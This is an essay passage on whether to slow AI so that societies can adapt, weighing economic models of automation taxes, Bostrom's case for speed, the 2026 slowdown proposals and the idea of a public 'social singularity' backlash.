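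AI might also speed up changes of opinion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. This is unusual, since adults rarely change settled views. But the result may not carry over to questions such as whether a machine should raise a child, which are partly about values, because an AI system can't answer them just by showing people evidence, as it can with a claim about a past event. People may also become more suspicious of AI's arguments as it gets better at persuading them, which would make them slower to accept its good advice as well as its bad.

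## Whether to slow AI so that adaptation can keep up

According to the argument, AI will change societies faster than they can adapt unless people slow it down. Slowing it would give societies more time but would also delay whatever good AI can do. Economists have studied this trade-off for earlier kinds of automation, and some have calculated how fast that automation should have happened.

### When a slower transition is worth its cost

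A firm usually automates a job once a machine can do it more cheaply, whether or not the people who did the job have anywhere else to go. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate when a temporary tax on the machines would leave society better off. In their model, people in a job that machines can do earn only what the machine would cost:

w = (1 + τ)/A

Here w is the wage as a fraction of its old level, A is how much work a machine does for the price of one worker at the old wage, and τ is the tax rate on machines. If A is 1.25, the wage falls to 80 percent of its old level without a tax, and to 88 percent with a 10 percent tax.

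The case for the tax depends on workers being slow to change jobs. Using American wage data for clerical, sales, production and transport jobs, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other work each year during their careers. They assume that new generations replaced another 2 percent a year. At these rates, about 63 percent of the original group would still depend on the old jobs after ten years. Generational replacement would account for a little under half of the movement, which only partly supports premise 4.

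The gain to these workers grows roughly in proportion to the tax, while the loss from using too few machines grows roughly with the square of the tax. If the tax is τ, the gain is a·τ and the loss is b·τ², then the best tax is a/(2b). A small tax is therefore better than none, but it should fall toward zero as workers leave, which shrinks a.

The best tax on the automation of routine jobs after 1985 would have been 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, then gradually reduced. Without the tax, the affected workers lost the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime consumption. The tax would have left them no worse off or slightly ahead, while everyone else would have given up one or two points of an 8 percent gain. If workers could save, the best policy would have prevented almost all of this automation for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology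 and promising to phase it in starting six years later.

The case for the tax disappears if a government can pay the displaced workers directly. That has proved difficult because officials have to work out who lost a job to a machine. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the American program for workers hurt by foreign trade paid less than one extra cent for every dollar of lost earnings.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for a similar policy without assuming that the government cares about inequality. Their argument relies on displaced workers being unable to borrow. Suppose a clerk loses her job, has no savings, and expects to earn her old salary again in five years. A dollar today is worth far more to her than a dollar then, but no bank will lend against her future pay. The firm that automates her job values the two dollars almost equally, apart from interest,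 so it automates sooner than is efficient.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years instead of 16. If automation approaches its final level exponentially, about 27 percent of it would be complete after ten years instead of 35 percent. Displaced workers gain 0.8 percent in welfare, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. This case for slowing automation also fails if transfers can fully relieve the displaced workers' shortage of cash. Transfers would have to provide about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to match the benefit of the tax, which Beraja and Zorzi think would cost far more in total than the government now spends on such help.

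*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) makes the strictest assumption about retraining, that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. A robot tax then helps the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap, because it narrows the pay gap between them and everyone else. The 2020 revision of an earlier discussion paper of the same title (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) gives tax rates of 5.1 percent for the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent for the next and 0.6 percent for the one after that. The tax ends when the last of these routine workers retire.

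This policy works only if young people believe the government will treat them less generously than their elders, since otherwise they have less reason to learn other skills. But each later government would be tempted to help the next group of routine workers too. The policy would also be unnecessary if older workers could retrain easily, as many did when factories expanded after 1900.

### Slowing the use of AI or slowing its invention

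All three models are about slowing the use of a technology that already exists. Lehr and Restrepo also calculated that if the technology itself had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax on automation. Slower invention protects wages in the same way as a tax, but it makes production more expensive and raises no revenue for the government to share out.

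This result counts against slowing AI research merely to protect jobs, but it depends on how the technology arrives. The automation in the study improved over about twenty years. The study also shows that slowing invention can be worthwhile when there is no tax, and is more likely to be when the advances come early, workers move slowly and the gap between winners and losers is large. An intelligence explosion could meet all these conditions.

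AI's falling price also makes a tax of this size much weaker. At the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues estimated, a 10 percent tax offsets less than four weeks of falling prices:

ln(1.1)/ln(4) ≈ 0.07 years.

A government would need a tax of about 1,500 percent to hold the price of a task done by AI at its present level for two years. Taxes that suited industrial robots would therefore barely delay AI in jobs where computing is the main cost. Rules on where firms may use AI, or a long notice period before they replace staff, would probably slow it more.

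Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a different reason for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause serious harm, and some industries can't return to the old technology once they have switched. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best plan is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no disaster occurs.

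Waiting to depend on a technology gives its flaws time to appear. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology has a dangerous flaw, and that such a flaw would have a 50 percent chance of coming to light each year. The chance that the flaw exists falls to about 11 percent after one year without trouble, 6 percent after two, and 3 percent after three. A hospital that waits two years before depending on the technology avoids much of the risk.

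Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. The case for waiting is weak if people can easily undo the harm, or if the firms that adopt the technology would bear all of it themselves. People also learn little by waiting if the danger appears only in systems that nobody has built yet. They would probably learn more from careful use in a few places than from a complete halt.

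For jobs and for most accidents, then, economic theory mainly supports slowing the use of AI. The case for slowing its development has to rest on harms that can occur without wide adoption, such as hacking, or on the loss of human control over AI.

### The proposals of 2026

Slowing development became a mainstream proposal in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, as ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei has called for "an extra year or two", and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter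 is part of the same campaign.

Evaluators inside a company can find out how fast it is moving, but they don't slow it down. Any slowdown would have to come from the second and third steps, which require competitors and governments to agree.

Chan and colleagues suggest more specific measures but don't say how long any slowdown should last. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or let development continue only after a company has adequate safeguards. Data center operators could prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting everything down. Companies could be required to test some automated research systems on networks cut off from the internet. Governments would also need tools to check whether a company or country was keeping to an agreement.

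They want governments to prepare these measures before an intelligence explosion begins, because it would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They also warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favored one.

The White House chose a looser arrangement. On September 29, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), described it as a form of self-policing. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

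### What an extra year or two would buy

New entrants replace only about 5 percent of the workforce in two years. Amodei's delay would therefore barely help any adaptation that depends on new generations, and nobody in the current debate is asking companies to wait the decades such adaptation would take.

Two extra years would help more with changes that adults can make themselves. In the earlier example, one in ten of the workers who lacked the right skills learned them each year, and a third of the workforce had them after three years. Two more years would raise that share to 48 percent, provided that people knew what to learn.

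The delay would probably be most useful for laws and defenses. The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act, so a legislature could pass a narrow law and still have more than a year to correct it. Hospitals would also have time to install existing protections. Chan and colleagues give a reason to spend the time preparing for biological threats in particular. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

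The form of the slowdown matters as much as its length. Suppose AI could produce ten years' worth of progress in one year. After a two-year pause, people would be better prepared, but all of that progress would still arrive within a year. If a speed limit spread it evenly over three years instead, each year would bring a little over three years' worth. The progress would be complete on the same date under both policies, but the speed limit would give people fewer changes to deal with at once and let them learn from the early ones. This favors limiting the rate of improvement over a simple pause, although regulators would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce the limit.

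A pause that did not limit chips could make the later change more abrupt. If the world's computing capacity for AI kept growing 3.3-fold a year, companies would have about eleven times as much after a two-year pause. They could then immediately run far more experiments and train much larger models, which might cancel part of the delay.

### The case against waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest moral case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who are now alive, all of whom will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. In one of his examples, people have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, building it raises life expectancy whenever

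(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence with never building it, but his approach can also support some delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A two-year wait would have to lower it by about 1.5 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent and that careful work could halve it should therefore accept the delay, but halving a 1 percent risk would not justify waiting even one year. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

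His calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would justify much more caution about extinction. It also assumes that superintelligence would soon bring enormous medical benefits, although running clinical trials and building factories take time. His objection is strongest against a general halt, since a rule that slowed the replacement of office staff but left medical research alone would postpone few cures.

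Competition is a more practical obstacle. Companies might all prefer a collective slowdown, but any company that slowed down alone might lose customers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, so a leading company that waited alone would give society very little extra time to adapt.

Governments have the same problem with higher stakes. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten to attack first. This fear makes each country less willing to slow down alone but gives them all a reason to want an agreement. Whether one is possible depends largely on verification, because a treaty that nobody could check would mostly restrain the countries that kept their word. The paper still lists verification as a subject for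 research funding.

The American government also opposes a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that the president had promised not to hold the technology back. Since many of the leading companies are American, an international limit would be hard to establish without his support. A serious accident could change the president's mind, but waiting for one would lose much of the time that a slowdown was meant to gain.

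Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, pointing to Meta's decision to hold back a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Holding back a model is a reasonable answer when the problem is a fault in one product, because the company can fix it before release. It works less well for unemployment or overloaded courts, which depend on what all the companies release together. If Meta waits while five others go ahead, a translator has hardly any more time to retrain.

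Together, these objections are stronger against a long general halt than against a delay of a year or two. They also suggest that the delay should cover the most dangerous abilities first, where a small reduction in risk could outweigh the drawbacks of waiting.

### How the forecast could defeat itself

In these proposals, companies and governments choose to slow AI, but people might also force them to, simply because they expect a singularity. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in how a society behaves, caused by the expected approach of the technological one. The reaction must be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protests and slow regulators don't qualify.

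Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, starts from the premise that people act on what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A belief that AI will soon take most jobs could similarly lead people to protest while they still have work. Jedlička uses this to criticize scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI without much resistance. He thinks such scenarios treat the public as onlookers.

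He expects people whose income depends on AI, including employees of AI companies and their suppliers, to form one group, and people who have lost work, status or independence because of AI to form an opposing one. Some people might also become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others might come to resent being monitored or directed by AI systems.

This idea has some historical support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may be better able to organize because many of those AI threatens are highly skilled, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. Public opinion on AI could also shift within a few years, as it did on same-sex marriage.

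However, he gives no probability or date for a social singularity, and he says its timing is hard to predict. He doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so people could disagree about whether one had happened. His paper gives more reason to think that forecasters have left something out than that a revolt is likely.

A social singularity wouldn't necessarily help people adapt. In one of Jedlička's possible futures, the reaction prevents the technological singularity, but in another, governments and companies ignore the warnings and the technological singularity arrives anyway. A government might also crush the opposition and become harder to challenge for decades. Restrictions that a frightened legislature passed in a month could be badly designed, and the conflict would take up attention that schools and courts needed to adapt.

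For the forecast dates, the main consequence is that the earliest ones are the most likely to provoke resistance. If AI seemed about to take over AI research in 2027, people would have a strong reason to act at once, whereas slow progress toward 2045 might alarm hardly anyone. The figures below are invented, and they assume that a successful slowdown moves the event into the next period:

| Start of an intelligence explosion | Probability if nobody slows AI | Chance that people delay it | Probability after allowing for delay |
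|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 2029 to 2034 | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 30% | 0% | 36% |

Accounting for the public reaction halves the estimated chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median moves only from the start of 2031 to early 2033. A forecaster who ignores the public reaction may therefore be badly wrong about the next few years and still have a reasonable median.

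Expecting superintelligence soon can also make it arrive sooner. A government that believes its rival is close may spend more on its own program, and investors who expect it soon may fund more data centers. Since early 2025, forecasts of AGI within a few years have coincided with record spending on AI, though this doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the spending.

The possibility of a deliberate slowdown makes the forecasts harder to grade. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, the forecasters may have misjudged the technology, or people may have taken the warning seriously and slowed development. Telling which happened would require knowing whether companies slowed down and by how much. Eight months of pauses could explain why an event expected in late 2027 came in the middle of 2028, but they couldn't explain its absence in 2035. Forecasters could make grading easier by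 publishing two dates, one that assumes no deliberate slowdown and one that accounts for how they expect people to react.
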